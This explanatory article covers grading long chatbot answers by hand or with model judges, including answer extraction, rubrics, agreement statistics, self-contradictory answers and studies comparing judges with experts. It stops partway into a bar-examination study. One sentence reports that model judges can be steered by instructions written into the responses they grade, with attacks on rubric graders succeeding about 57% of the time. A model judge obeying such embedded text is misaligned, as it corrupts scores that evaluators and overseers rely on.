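# Grading Long Chatbot Answers by Hand or by Model, and How Contradictions in Them Are Missed

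## What grading a long free-form answer involves

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most questions in prose. Measuring how often a model is right requires grading that prose, which means reading an answer and deciding whether it is correct or how good it is. The hardest answers to grade are long-form ones, which run to several paragraphs or more and have no fixed format from which a grader could read off a verdict. In hand grading, a person reads the answer and assigns the verdict or score. The alternative is to prompt a language model, called a model judge, to grade another model's output, a practice often called LLM-as-a-judge.

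Many chatbot answers are longer than necessary. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts for which a short reply is enough. For each prompt they wrote a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest reply that is still correct and clear, and counted how many extra characters each of 76 models wrote. The median excess differed between models by an order of magnitude. Graders therefore often have to find a one-sentence answer in a page of text.

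### Why multiple choice and string matching fall short

Evaluators can avoid reading answers by using a fixed format such as multiple choice, where software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) object in *Judging the Judges* that this narrows the range of abilities a test can cover and has moved away from how people use the models. A correct choice also doesn't show what the model would have written without the options.

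In string matching, the model writes freely and software searches its text for a reference answer, which is a known correct answer. Exact match requires the response to equal the reference character for character, so "Leo Messi" fails where the reference is "Lionel Messi". Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, for which they graded five question-answering systems by hand on real information-seeking questions. One older system, which retrieves passages and gives short answers, scored 59.2% by exact match and 68.9% by hand. The chatbots' answers were too long for exact match, so the researchers accepted any response that contained the reference. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 57.9% by this method and 73.0% by hand, a wider gap than the older system's. Matching also ranked the older system above ChatGPT-3.5, although human graders scored it four points lower.

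Searching an answer for the correct string can also give credit to wrong answers. The letters of "no" occur in "now", "not" and "know", so a search that ignores word boundaries finds the answer "no" in almost any paragraph.

Many evaluators compromise by telling the model to end with a line such as "Final answer:" and letting a search pattern pick up what follows. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tried this on 36 models and 15 tasks. Llama-3 70B broke the format in more than 60% of its answers to open-form mathematics questions. Keeping to the format was no guarantee either. Gemma-3 27B followed it almost perfectly on questions about a given passage and still lost 28.7 percentage points of accuracy, because the text after the marker did not match the reference closely enough, often through sheer wordiness. (The accuracy they took as true came from a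 model judge, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 checks.)

Studies differ in how they handle answers that cannot be extracted. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped 17% of responses on average because its extraction patterns could not find an answer or a confidence statement. Some of these responses had the right content but only implied the answer. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records extraction failures separately from wrong answers, then counts both as incorrect. Either way, the final score depends on both what the model knows and whether it followed the required format.

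### Finding, comparing, deciding

Grading free text takes three steps. The grader finds the answer in the response, compares it with a standard and assigns a verdict. A person may do all three in one reading without noticing that they are separate steps, but some prompts for model judges list them one by one.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions written by subject experts, uses a prompt that tells a judge model how to grade each response. The judge must first copy out the response's final answer, or write "None" if there is no exact final answer. It then explains whether that answer differs meaningfully from the reference, but must not solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. Finally, it answers "yes" if the two match, allowing a small margin of error for numbers, or "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity.

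Answer extraction means deciding which statement in a long response counts as its answer. Unlike a one-word reply, a worked solution may contain many candidates. *TERMINATOR* (2026) gives the example of a final answer of 42, where the same number appears dozens of times in intermediate calculations and abandoned attempts. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, uses a separate prompt for extraction. The model takes the expression in a marked box or, if there is none, the final numerical or declarative conclusion. If the solution contains several answers, the model lists them all, separated by commas, which leaves any conflict for the comparison step.

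Graders usually compare a long answer with a reference answer or a rubric. Reference answers suit questions with a single right answer, but they can be too narrow. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined physics questions from a benchmark and found one on metal fatigue whose reference answer assumes 10⁷ load cycles. A value of 10⁶ is equally standard, but a grader who follows the reference would fail a model for using it.

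A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points, that the grader applies. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form in which the grader answers yes or no for each criterion, and every question can have its own list. Rubrics can therefore be used to grade medical advice or a legal argument, where no single sentence is the right answer. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought to include, and *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, warns that a rubric does not catch every fundamental error.

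Graders can use more than two verdicts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) uses "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted" to distinguish declining to answer from answering wrongly.

### One answer, two answers or several

A grader can score one answer on its own, choose the better of two, or rank several at once. Researchers call these formats pointwise, pairwise and listwise.

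A grader who compares answers doesn't have to decide what a 6 out of 10 means. *SoK* reports a study in which attorneys recovered the order of the answers' levels almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, and barely at all when they scored them with a rubric. But the better of two answers may still be wrong, and a bare preference doesn't include the reasons that law examiners have a duty to give. The order of the answers can also sway pairwise judges, as can verbosity bias, a preference for the longer answer when the extra length adds nothing of value.

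Ranking several answers at once takes less work than judging every pair, since ten answers make 45 pairs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that this approach also gives the judge the most material for comparison, if the judge is capable enough to use it.

### What a model judge's prompt contains

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical template for scoring one answer. The template first gives the model the role of expert evaluator, then lists the qualities to rate (helpfulness, accuracy and clarity) and sets a scale from 1 to 10. Next come the question and the response. The template ends with the output format, which is a step-by-step analysis followed by a whole-number score.

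Designers add to this basic prompt as the task requires. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists a reference answer, a rubric, and worked examples with known verdicts as the usual additions. One benefit it lists for a reference answer is discouraging a preference for wordy or irrelevant material. Other prompts are very short. The one that Wang and colleagues (2023) used with GPT-3.5 supplied the question, the reference answers and the response, and required a plain Yes or No, though that judge did much worse on long answers with a lot of added information. Thakur and colleagues compared four prompts of 45 to 301 tokens (word fragments) and found that detailed guidelines helped only the strongest judges. The weaker ones agreed less with human graders as the prompt grew.

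Thakur and colleagues gave their human graders similar guidelines. An underspecified answer fails. Unnecessary words don't count against an answer, and extra information is acceptable unless it is incorrect or conflicts with the rest of the answer. Human graders who were unsure could write "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" and have the case reviewed, but the model judges had to reply "correct" or "incorrect".

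Unlike a human reader, a model judge can end up following instructions written into the response it is grading, because the response is in the same prompt as the grading instructions. *SoK* cites tests in which such attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

### A worked example: the pool

A pipe fills a pool in 6 hours and a drain empties it in 8. If both are open, will an empty pool be full within 20 hours?

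Each hour the pipe adds 1/6 of a pool and the drain removes 1/8. The net rate is 1/6 − 1/8 = 4/24 − 3/24 = 1/24 of a pool per hour, so the pool takes 24 hours to fill and the answer is no. After 20 hours the pool is five sixths full. The shortest sufficient answer would be "No, it takes 24 hours."

Suppose instead that a chatbot writes four paragraphs. It starts with "Yes", correctly derives the figure of 24 hours, and ends with general advice about checking the drain valve and watching the water level. It never returns to the "Yes". Three careful graders, all using the reference answer "no", could mark it as follows.

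| What the grader takes as the answer | Answer found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The opening | Yes | Incorrect |
| The derived figure | 24 hours, which is more than 20, so no | Correct |
| The whole response, which must be consistent | None, since "Yes" and 24 hours cannot both hold | Incorrect |

The graders agree about the arithmetic and the reference. They disagree about what the response's answer is, which they have to decide before comparing it with the reference. Two of them happen to reach the same verdict here. If the response had opened with "No" and then mistakenly given a figure of 12 hours, the grader who takes the opening as the answer would pass it and the other two would fail it. Under a rubric with one point each for the net rate, the filling time and the yes-or-no answer, the original response would get two points out of three.

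Published grading instructions differ on how to treat an answer that contradicts itself. The template in *SealQA* (2025), a benchmark for models that search the web, denies credit to an answer with any internal inconsistency, so the pool response fails. The fallback rule in *HLE-Verified* grades the final numerical or declarative conclusion, which is probably the 24 hours, so the response would pass. Both rules are defensible, but there is good reason to require consistency when the grade is supposed to reflect what users take away, because a user who stops reading after the first word gets the wrong answer.

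### Kinds of inconsistency

The pool response contains a self-contradiction, meaning two or more statements in one answer that cannot all be true. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a model judge a strict test for this. The two claims must be incompatible and concern the same object or conclusion under the same conditions, and the response must not withdraw either claim or present it as an alternative. The judge must also point to the two passages, which in the pool response are the opening "Yes" and the figure of 24 hours. A direct contradiction of this sort is always a fault.

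A conclusion that does not follow from its reasoning is a different error from a contradiction. An example is the reply "The pipe works faster than the drain, so the water rises; therefore the pool is not full within 20 hours." Every statement in it is true and no two of them conflict, but rising water is no reason to think that the pool will take more than 20 hours to fill. Wang and colleagues (2026) put such cases in a separate category, reasoning that is only for show. A grader who checks only the final answer will pass the reply, which may be acceptable for a trivia question but not for a mathematical proof.

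Responses also correct themselves, as in "Yes. Working it through, though, the pool needs 24 hours, so the answer is no." This is not a contradiction, because the correction replaces the earlier statement, and the corrected answer is the one to grade. A grader who reads only the opening would mistakenly mark the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues (2026) still count visible backtracking as a flaw of presentation, because it shows the user draft working.

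A hedged reply can cover both outcomes, as in "It may be full within 20 hours, though it could take as long as 24." This is not a contradiction under the strict test, because neither half is a definite claim. The template in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* allows hedging only if the response fully includes the reference answer and nothing in it is incorrect or contradictory. The hedged reply gets no credit under that rule because it never says no. A reply such as "With the drain shut, yes, in 6 hours; with both open, no" is different because it answers a separate question for each condition, and both answers are correct.

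### Errors and agreement

A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader marks as correct. A false negative is a right answer that the grader marks as incorrect, like the defensible answer to the metal-fatigue question. Both terms depend on a settled rule about what counts as right. If a contradictory response counts as wrong, the grader who takes the derived figure in the pool example commits a false positive. If the response is graded by its derivation, the other two graders commit false negatives. The two kinds of error can cancel out in an average, so a grader who makes five of each among 100 answers reports the right overall score despite misgrading ten answers.

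Often no settled verdicts exist, and researchers measure how far two graders agree. The raw percentage flatters graders who pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader awards each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

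Suppose two graders mark 100 answers. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on the other 10, each passing five that the other fails. Raw agreement is 0.90. Each grader passes 90 answers and fails 10. If they assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which answers should fail, since the graders agreed on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them failed.

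Model judges can have high raw agreement but a much lower kappa. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of how models adapt to context, two model judges agreed on 90.8% of verdicts about whether an outcome was correct, but their kappa was 0.453. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with human experts on pairs of chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Part of the gap between those two figures may come from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. As an example of high kappas, pairs of human annotators in the short-answer data of Wang and colleagues (2023) reached values between 0.86 and 1.

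Thakur and colleagues criticize kappa because it computes chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate, and so treats a difference in leniency as part of the baseline when it is part of what one wants to measure. They prefer Scott's pi, which pools the two pass rates. When the rates are equal, as in the example of 100 answers, the two coefficients are the same. Neither coefficient reveals a mistake that both graders share. For example, two graders who always take the opening of a response as its answer will agree perfectly on every question, including the pool question.

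## What published evaluations show about reading answers by hand

Evaluators still read chatbot answers themselves, but often only a sample. In the 2025 and 2026 evaluations discussed here, software or a model judge assigned the verdicts behind the main results. When people read responses, they were checking those verdicts or studying particular errors. By contrast, Wang and colleagues graded the answers of five question-answering systems by hand in 2023.

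### Reasons for hand grading

One reason to read answers by hand is that the model judging them may be wrong. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined a benchmark for sycophancy, here meaning a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects. They could score multiple-choice answers by exact match, but they needed a language model to grade free-form answers to mathematical and medical questions. They cite an earlier complaint that researchers usually score sycophancy with judges not validated against human perception. Four annotators therefore labelled 48 responses as correct, incorrect or erroneous, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

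The judge did fairly well on the 38 responses that were complete. The annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.63, and the judge agreed with their majority at 0.70. On responses that all four annotators labelled alike, its kappa was 0.93. When the judge disagreed with the majority, it almost always failed a response that the annotators had passed. Gupta and colleagues argue that this bias largely cancels out, because all their results are differences between two versions of a prompt and the error is roughly equal across versions. The evidence for equal error is thin, however, because the judge differed from the majority on six of the 35 responses compared, which is very few for comparing error across six prompt versions.

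Evaluators may also have no reference answer to compare with. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models apply a concept in the same way when they write something and when they later evaluate it. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right choice, and then answer the new question. No answer key could list every acceptable rewrite. The researchers used GPT-5 Pro to check whether 200 outputs followed the formal instructions, and it rejected 37 after being told to reject an output when in doubt.

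The researchers then read ten of the rejected outputs and ten of the accepted ones and found that all 20 had followed the instructions. Mancoridis and Hitzig conclude that malformed outputs are unlikely to explain their results. That is probably right, but ten rejected outputs are a small sample. If nine of the 37 rejected outputs had broken the instructions, a random ten of the 37 would still include none of those nine about 4% of the time.

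Evaluators sometimes read answers by hand to study the errors themselves. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,466 Korean examination questions with images. A model judge graded the main results, but its verdicts don't show why an answer was wrong. Two authors therefore read each of 75 responses in which the reasoning version of a model had missed a question that the ordinary version got right. They checked each response against the image, question and reference answer, and settled disagreements by discussion.

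In one engineering case, the ordinary and reasoning versions both misread the same diagram. The ordinary version noticed its mistake partway through and corrected it, while the reasoning version built a consistent solution on the misreading. A grader who only looked for conflicting statements would have preferred the wrong response. Correct answers can also mislead graders. Lee and colleagues read 60 correct answers that GPT-5 Mini gave without the images, and found that it had often relied on clues in the text or ruled out the other options.

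The more responses an evaluation has, the harder it is for people to read them all. Lee and colleagues used a model judge on the full benchmark so that scoring would scale, and read only samples by hand. A small set makes hand grading feasible, but none of these evaluations gives the size of its set as the reason for grading by hand.

Some evaluators use a second model, rather than people, to check the first model's work. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had GPT-6 Astra locate 3,197 errors in the reasoning of two other models. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked 48 of these errors and confirmed 42. People could have read all 48 cases, and their confirmation would have been stronger evidence, since two related models may make the same mistakes.

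### What confused the judge in SimpleQA Verified

Hand reading can also show where a judge's instructions are unclear. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) selected and corrected 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test that calls for short factual answers such as a name, date or number. They kept its three verdicts of "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Models often reply at greater length than the questions require. The researchers had the existing judge grade responses from several models ten times each, at a setting that makes its output more random, and then read the responses whose grades varied most.

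Some of these responses were right but contained extra information. One model, when asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, correctly named Sri Prakasa and added that his term lasted until May 1950. Other responses gave a number close to the reference answer, such as 180 stars per hour where the reference was 200.

The judge was also unsure whether some responses counted as attempts. One response was that the model could not find the footballer in question, followed by possible reasons. Another was that a television series never gives the exact number of years a character had worked in his department, although the reference answer was seven.

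Haas and colleagues changed both the reference answers and the judge's prompt. Numerical references now include an acceptable range. For example, the old judge failed a response that gave 8,333 United Nations volunteers where the reference was 8,282, while the new judge accepts any number from 8,199 to 8,365. They also added more examples of evasive replies to the prompt, along with an instruction to grade only the part of a response that directly answers the question. These additions lengthened the prompt from 963 words to 1,124.

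This method finds only the responses that the judge grades inconsistently. If the judge gives a response the same wrong grade ten times, no person reads it. A self-contradictory answer could easily be missed, because a judge that always bases its grade on the same one of two conflicting statements will look perfectly reliable. The instruction to ignore additional material also makes an exception for statements that contradict the reference, but not for extra statements that contradict each other. A response that correctly named Sri Prakasa and then gave two different dates for the end of his term would still pass.

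### Rules for a response that gives two answers

The revised prompt also has a rule for hedged responses that mention several candidate answers. The judge grades the candidate given as the final answer, or marks the response "not attempted" if there is none. Haas and colleagues introduced the rule so that listing several guesses doesn't improve a model's score.

The choice of rule can change a model's score noticeably. The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and answers the other ten with lists of guesses that include the right answer. If the lists count as correct, both shares and the score are 60%. If they count as not attempted, the shares are 50% and 55.6%, and the score is 52.6%. If they count as incorrect, the score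 is 50%.

Li and colleagues instruct their judge to grade the final answer if a response explicitly replaces an earlier one, and to return "undetermined" if the judge cannot establish a single final answer. The judge must not solve the problem itself or derive an answer from intermediate work.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models express confidence, uses a more lenient prompt. Its judge passes an answer that "matches, implies or covers" the reference, and ignores any explanation and any wording that signals doubt.

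The table shows how far these rules diverge on the pool example. It applies each rule to the original response, the version that corrects itself and the hedged reply. The reference answer is "no", because the pool takes 24 hours to fill.

| Rule | "Yes", then 24 hours, with no correction | "Yes", then "so the answer is no" | "It may be full within 20 hours, though it could take as long as 24" |
|---|---|---|---|
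| Li and colleagues | Undetermined, or incorrect if the 24 hours is only intermediate work | Correct | Undetermined |
| Yeh and colleagues | Correct, or incorrect if the 24 hours is only explanation | Correct | Probably correct |
| Haas and colleagues | Incorrect | Correct | Not attempted |

The response that corrects itself passes under all three rules. The original response fails under the rule of Haas and colleagues, because the "Yes" is a plain statement that contradicts the reference. The other two prompts leave room for interpretation. A judge that follows Li and colleagues has to decide whether the 24 hours is a second answer, which would leave no single final answer, or a step in the working, which would make "Yes" the final answer. Under the prompt of Yeh and colleagues, the 24 hours implies the right answer, but it is also part of an explanation that the judge should ignore.

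That conflict hardly arises in the study by Yeh and colleagues, who asked models to answer in at most one sentence. It would matter if another evaluator reused the prompt for answers of several paragraphs.

Unlike the other verdicts, "undetermined" marks a response as one that a person should read. But a judge can return this verdict only for the responses it is given. Li and colleagues first use software to compare the stated final answer with the reference, and consult the judge only when the software finds no answer or no match. The judge can therefore accept right answers that the software missed, but it never receives a response that contradicts itself and ends with the correct answer, because the software has already passed it.

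### Taking the opening as the answer

Software that reads only the beginning of a response has the opposite weakness. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether Llama-3-8B agrees with users whatever they say. In one conversation, the user claims that cats are better pets than dogs, and in another, that dogs are better pets than cats. The model must reply "YES" or "NO" and then explain. If it usually agrees with both claims, it is being sycophantic.

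Software sorted 2,000 responses in three stages. It first checked whether the first word was "YES" or "NO", which was enough to sort 67% of them. It then searched the start of each of the first three sentences for either word, and finally looked for phrases such as "I agree" or "I don't think so". These two stages sorted another 29%. Buchan left the remaining 4% out of the analysis.

To validate the software, Buchan drew 100 responses from the two later stages and compared the software's verdicts with those of an independent judge. The two agreed on 95 or 96 of the responses. The main text describes this as agreement with human judgement, but the appendix identifies the judge as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

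Some errors came from the software misreading negations such as "absolutely not", which was easy to fix. The others came from responses that opened with one stance and then argued for the opposite, which made up about 2% of the responses sorted in the later stages. Buchan regards these responses as ambiguous, and no search pattern could resolve them.

If the 2% comes from the sample of 100, it rests on about two responses, and the true rate could be anywhere from a fraction of 1% to about 7%. The figure also excludes the 1,340 responses settled by their first word, where contradictions are most likely to be missed. Buchan treats this first stage as practically free of error and drew no responses from it for the check. But a response that opens with "YES" and then argues against the user's claim would count as agreement at this stage, just as the pool response would count as "Yes". The check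 therefore gives no estimate of how many of the 1,340 contradict themselves.

### Extraction errors and unfinished answers

A response may be marked wrong because the model answered incorrectly or because the software extracted its answer incorrectly. Lee and colleagues designed their human check to tell the two apart. Three annotators reviewed 600 responses, 100 from each of six models, and saw both the full response and the extracted answer. They first labelled the extraction as a match, a mismatch or, if the response never gave a complete answer, "no answer". Then they judged correctness twice, once from the full response and once from the extracted answer. If the full response is right and the extracted answer is wrong, the extraction caused the error.

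Overall, the judge agreed with the annotators far more often when grading was based on extracted answers (0.921) than on full responses (0.742). These are raw proportions, not kappas. The gap was widest for reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, agreement was 0.880 with extracted answers and 0.326 with full responses. For the small Qwen3-2B, it was 0.980 with both.

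| Responses | Agreement, extracted answer | Agreement, full response |
|---|---|---|
| With a complete final answer | 0.910 | 0.796 |
| Without one | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| All | 0.921 | 0.742 |

Lee and colleagues take this as support for grading the extracted answer, especially when responses are long. Extraction makes the judge's task easier, but the higher figure measures agreement about the extracted statement. A judge and an annotator can agree perfectly about a statement that was not the response's real answer, so the separate label for extraction is necessary. Extraction also removes everything that might conflict with the chosen statement, so a judge that sees only the extracted answer cannot notice when the response contradicts itself.

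Many of the disagreements the researchers read came from the form of the answer. Some models wrote out the content of the correct option instead of its letter, so a right answer could be marked wrong. Disagreement was also common when a response gave long, partly correct reasoning but no clear final answer. People also found such responses harder to grade. Annotators agreed with each other 99% of the time on Qwen3-2B and 91% on Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

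Annotators can agree much less on responses that are cut off. Gupta and colleagues had four annotators label 48 responses, ten of which had reached the length limit before they were finished. Agreement on these ten had a kappa of only 0.14, against 0.63 on the complete responses. Ten responses are too few for a precise estimate, but low agreement is unsurprising because the annotators had to guess whether an unfinished derivation would reach the right answer. Gupta and colleagues left these responses out when they validated the judge.

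The experiment had to include unfinished responses, so it needed a rule for scoring them. A response that never states an answer cannot match the answer the user proposed, so it counts as not giving in to the user. Breaking off before stating an answer therefore improves the model's score in this test, whereas Li and colleagues count an unfinished response as a failure.

Such a rule can distort a comparison if one version of a prompt produces more unfinished responses than another. Gupta and colleagues moved a request for a concise answer from the user's objection to the original question and measured how often each model then gave in. Qwen3-4B reached the length limit in 21% of responses with one placement and 38% with the other. Adjusting for this imbalance changed the estimated difference between Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B only from 6.1 to 6.3 percentage points. The researchers excluded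 two other prompt versions that didn't ask for brevity from all Qwen3-4B comparisons because nearly 90% of its responses to them were unfinished.

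## Agreement between model judges and expert graders on long outputs

In most of the evaluations above, people read a sample of responses to check a model judge. Other researchers run studies mainly to make this comparison. They have experts and model judges grade the same outputs and count how often the verdicts match. The results show how far a judge could replace the experts, where they disagree, and whether a rubric or a reference answer increases agreement.

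This design treats the expert's verdict as correct, so it counts every disagreement as the judge's error, even if the expert overlooked a mistake that the judge caught. Deciding who is right requires further evidence, such as a verifiable final answer, which is easier to get for a mathematical proof than for a research report. Agreement among the experts also matters, because a judge can hardly match a standard that the experts don't share.

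### LongJudgeBench

Until recently, researchers tested judges mostly on short texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) list seven earlier benchmarks whose outputs average between 94 and 446 tokens. Their own benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 instances, and its outputs average about 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words of English. It covers five scenarios:

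- **Deep research**, in which a system searches the web and writes a report. Three experts scored each of 200 Chinese reports for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. For a second set of 640 reports in Chinese and English, two annotators scored structure, presentation and bias, without checking every fact.
- **Scientific surveys.** Two computer scientists ranked four surveys on each of 41 topics.
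- **Creative writing.** Professional evaluators chose the better of two pieces.
- **Long-chain analysis.** Annotators decided whether the final answer of a worked solution was correct.
- **Systematic reviews** of medical research. Eight graduate students chose the more insightful of two reviews.

Chen and colleagues tested eight judges: Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, and Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode. They tested no Claude or Gemini model, and GPT-5.2 is older than the GPT-6 Astra that Li and colleagues used, so the results don't describe the strongest judges available at the end of 2026. Each judge graded in four settings: with instructions only, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both a rubric and a reference.

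For worked solutions, accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the experts'. For everything else, it is the share of pairs in which the judge and the experts prefer the same output. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, averaged 0.674. The mean over all 32 combinations was 0.564, and only 12 exceeded 0.60.

These averages combine very different tasks. The table gives the mean accuracy of the eight judges on each one.

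| What the judges graded | Instructions only | With a rubric | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese research reports | 0.548 | 0.708 | 0.627 |
| Chinese and English research reports | 0.418 | 0.479 | 0.421 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 0.545 | 0.618 | 0.609 |
| Content of scientific surveys | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.543 |
| Creative writing | 0.577 | 0.578 | No references |
| Final answers of worked solutions | 0.549 | 0.547 | 0.817 |
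| Insight of medical reviews | 0.516 | 0.476 | 0.503 |

Giving judges a reference greatly improved accuracy only for final answers, where it rose from 0.549 to 0.817. With creative writing excluded, the overall average rose from 0.526 to 0.587, and almost three quarters of that gain came from final answers. This is unsurprising, because the human annotators had decided whether each answer matched the reference, and a judge without the reference had to solve the problem before it could grade the answer. The solutions were also hard to grade, since they came from a set on which strong models had disagreed.

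References helped judges little on research reports, probably because a good report may cover different ground from the reference. Rubrics were more useful for reports but lowered accuracy on the content of surveys and on medical reviews. On average, giving judges both a reference and a rubric was no better than giving them a reference alone.

A model's general ability was a poor guide to its accuracy as a judge. Given only instructions, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the eight judges on final answers (0.709), but it averaged 0.461 over all tasks, well below the 0.546 of the much smaller Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off.

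### Ties and the chance level

Chen and colleagues describe the mean of 0.564 as only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random choices. This comparison is imperfect, because a judge's preference counts as right only if it matches the experts' exactly, including ties. For example, if the experts never give two reports the same score, but a judge that awards whole numbers gives both reports an 8 in 30% of pairs, all those pairs count as wrong. If the judge guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 0.35. A judge is also marked wrong when it refuses to grade an output or when the output is too long for it to read.

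Ties, where a judge gives different reports equal scores, probably explain much of one judge's low accuracy. On the Chinese and English research reports, Qwen3-32B without thinking scored 0.393 with instructions only, which appears worse than tossing a coin. But its Kendall's tau, which measures whether two graders put outputs in the same order, was 0.272. A positive tau means that the judge ordered more pairs the same way as the experts than the opposite way, so it shared some of their preferences. Without ties or failures, a tau of 0.272 would correspond to an accuracy of (1 + 0.272) / 2, or 0.636.

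The best judge also depends on the measure. By average rank correlation, it was Qwen3-32B with a rubric and thinking turned off, rather than Qwen3-Max with references.

### Length and superficial coverage

The relationship between judges' accuracy and output length varied by dataset. Chen and colleagues gave four of the stronger judges instructions only and sorted each dataset's outputs into four groups by length. Accuracy generally declined with length for surveys, worked solutions, and the Chinese and English reports, though for the Chinese reports it peaked in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer creative writing, and medical reviews had no clear pattern. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of length, because longer outputs may also answer harder questions or come from different systems.

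A judge can mistake a long answer for a complete one. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field in the chemistry program Gaussian when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response, about 12,000 tokens long, explained Gaussian's syntax for fields, a second program and other general matters, but included only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and the human score was 5.87.

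In another case, the user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a recent communication method from Anthropic. The response spent most of its 14,000 tokens on a different streaming feature with a similar purpose. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the response 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

The gap in scores alone does not prove that the judge was misled, since a judge that gives nearly every report a 9 would produce the same gap. The second case is stronger evidence because the judge's explanation contains the confusion. Chen and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such errors occur.

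### When experts disagree with each other

The experts who scored the 200 Chinese reports agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. With a rubric, the eight judges matched the experts' average scores on 70.8% of pairs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the average of three experts' scores varies less than one expert's scores. Even so, on these reports the judges seem to have agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

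Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found less agreement on reports that answer computer science questions. Five experts ranked the reports in sets of three, taking 45 to 50 minutes per set. Two experts who ranked the same reports agreed on 55.0% of pairs, counting a tie from only one of them as a disagreement. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the experts on 51.6% of all pairs and on 62.4% of those where the experts agreed with each other. Ranking was harder because several of the six systems that wrote the reports were similar in quality.

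The researchers also varied how well the experts knew the subject. Near-experts picked existing questions in or close to their field. Deep experts wrote questions about their own current or past research and then compared the answers. The judge agreed with near-experts on 65.0% of 60 pairs and with deep experts on 57.3% of 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but cannot yet reproduce a specialist's assessment.

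That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A difference of under eight percentage points could easily arise by chance in samples of this size, and the two groups judged different questions and slightly different sets of systems. The pattern was also reversed on one quality. When the experts marked irrelevant paragraphs, the judge agreed with near-experts on 43.3% of pairs and with deep experts on 54.7%.

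Hwang and colleagues then returned to cases where an expert and the judge had disagreed about relevance, and showed the expert the judge's verdict and reason. Experts kept their own verdict only 15–17% of the time. In the remaining cases, near-experts more often adopted the judge's verdict, and deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion. An ordinary agreement study would have counted all of these cases as errors by the judge. But the second look doesn't prove the judge right, since the experts may just have found its reasons persuasive.

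The judge and the human graders disagree less when they answer the same question. The judge's coverage score, which measures how many of the expected points a report covers, matched near-experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but matched their coverage ratings on 58.3%. For citations, the experts and the judge at first each chose which claims to check. When they checked the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether a given source was relevant to it.

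### One essay, scored 1, 7 and 8

Experts can also disagree when they have the same materials and notice the same fault. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council graded 15 answers to a mock bar examination. The examiners and 26 model judges all received the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's essay.

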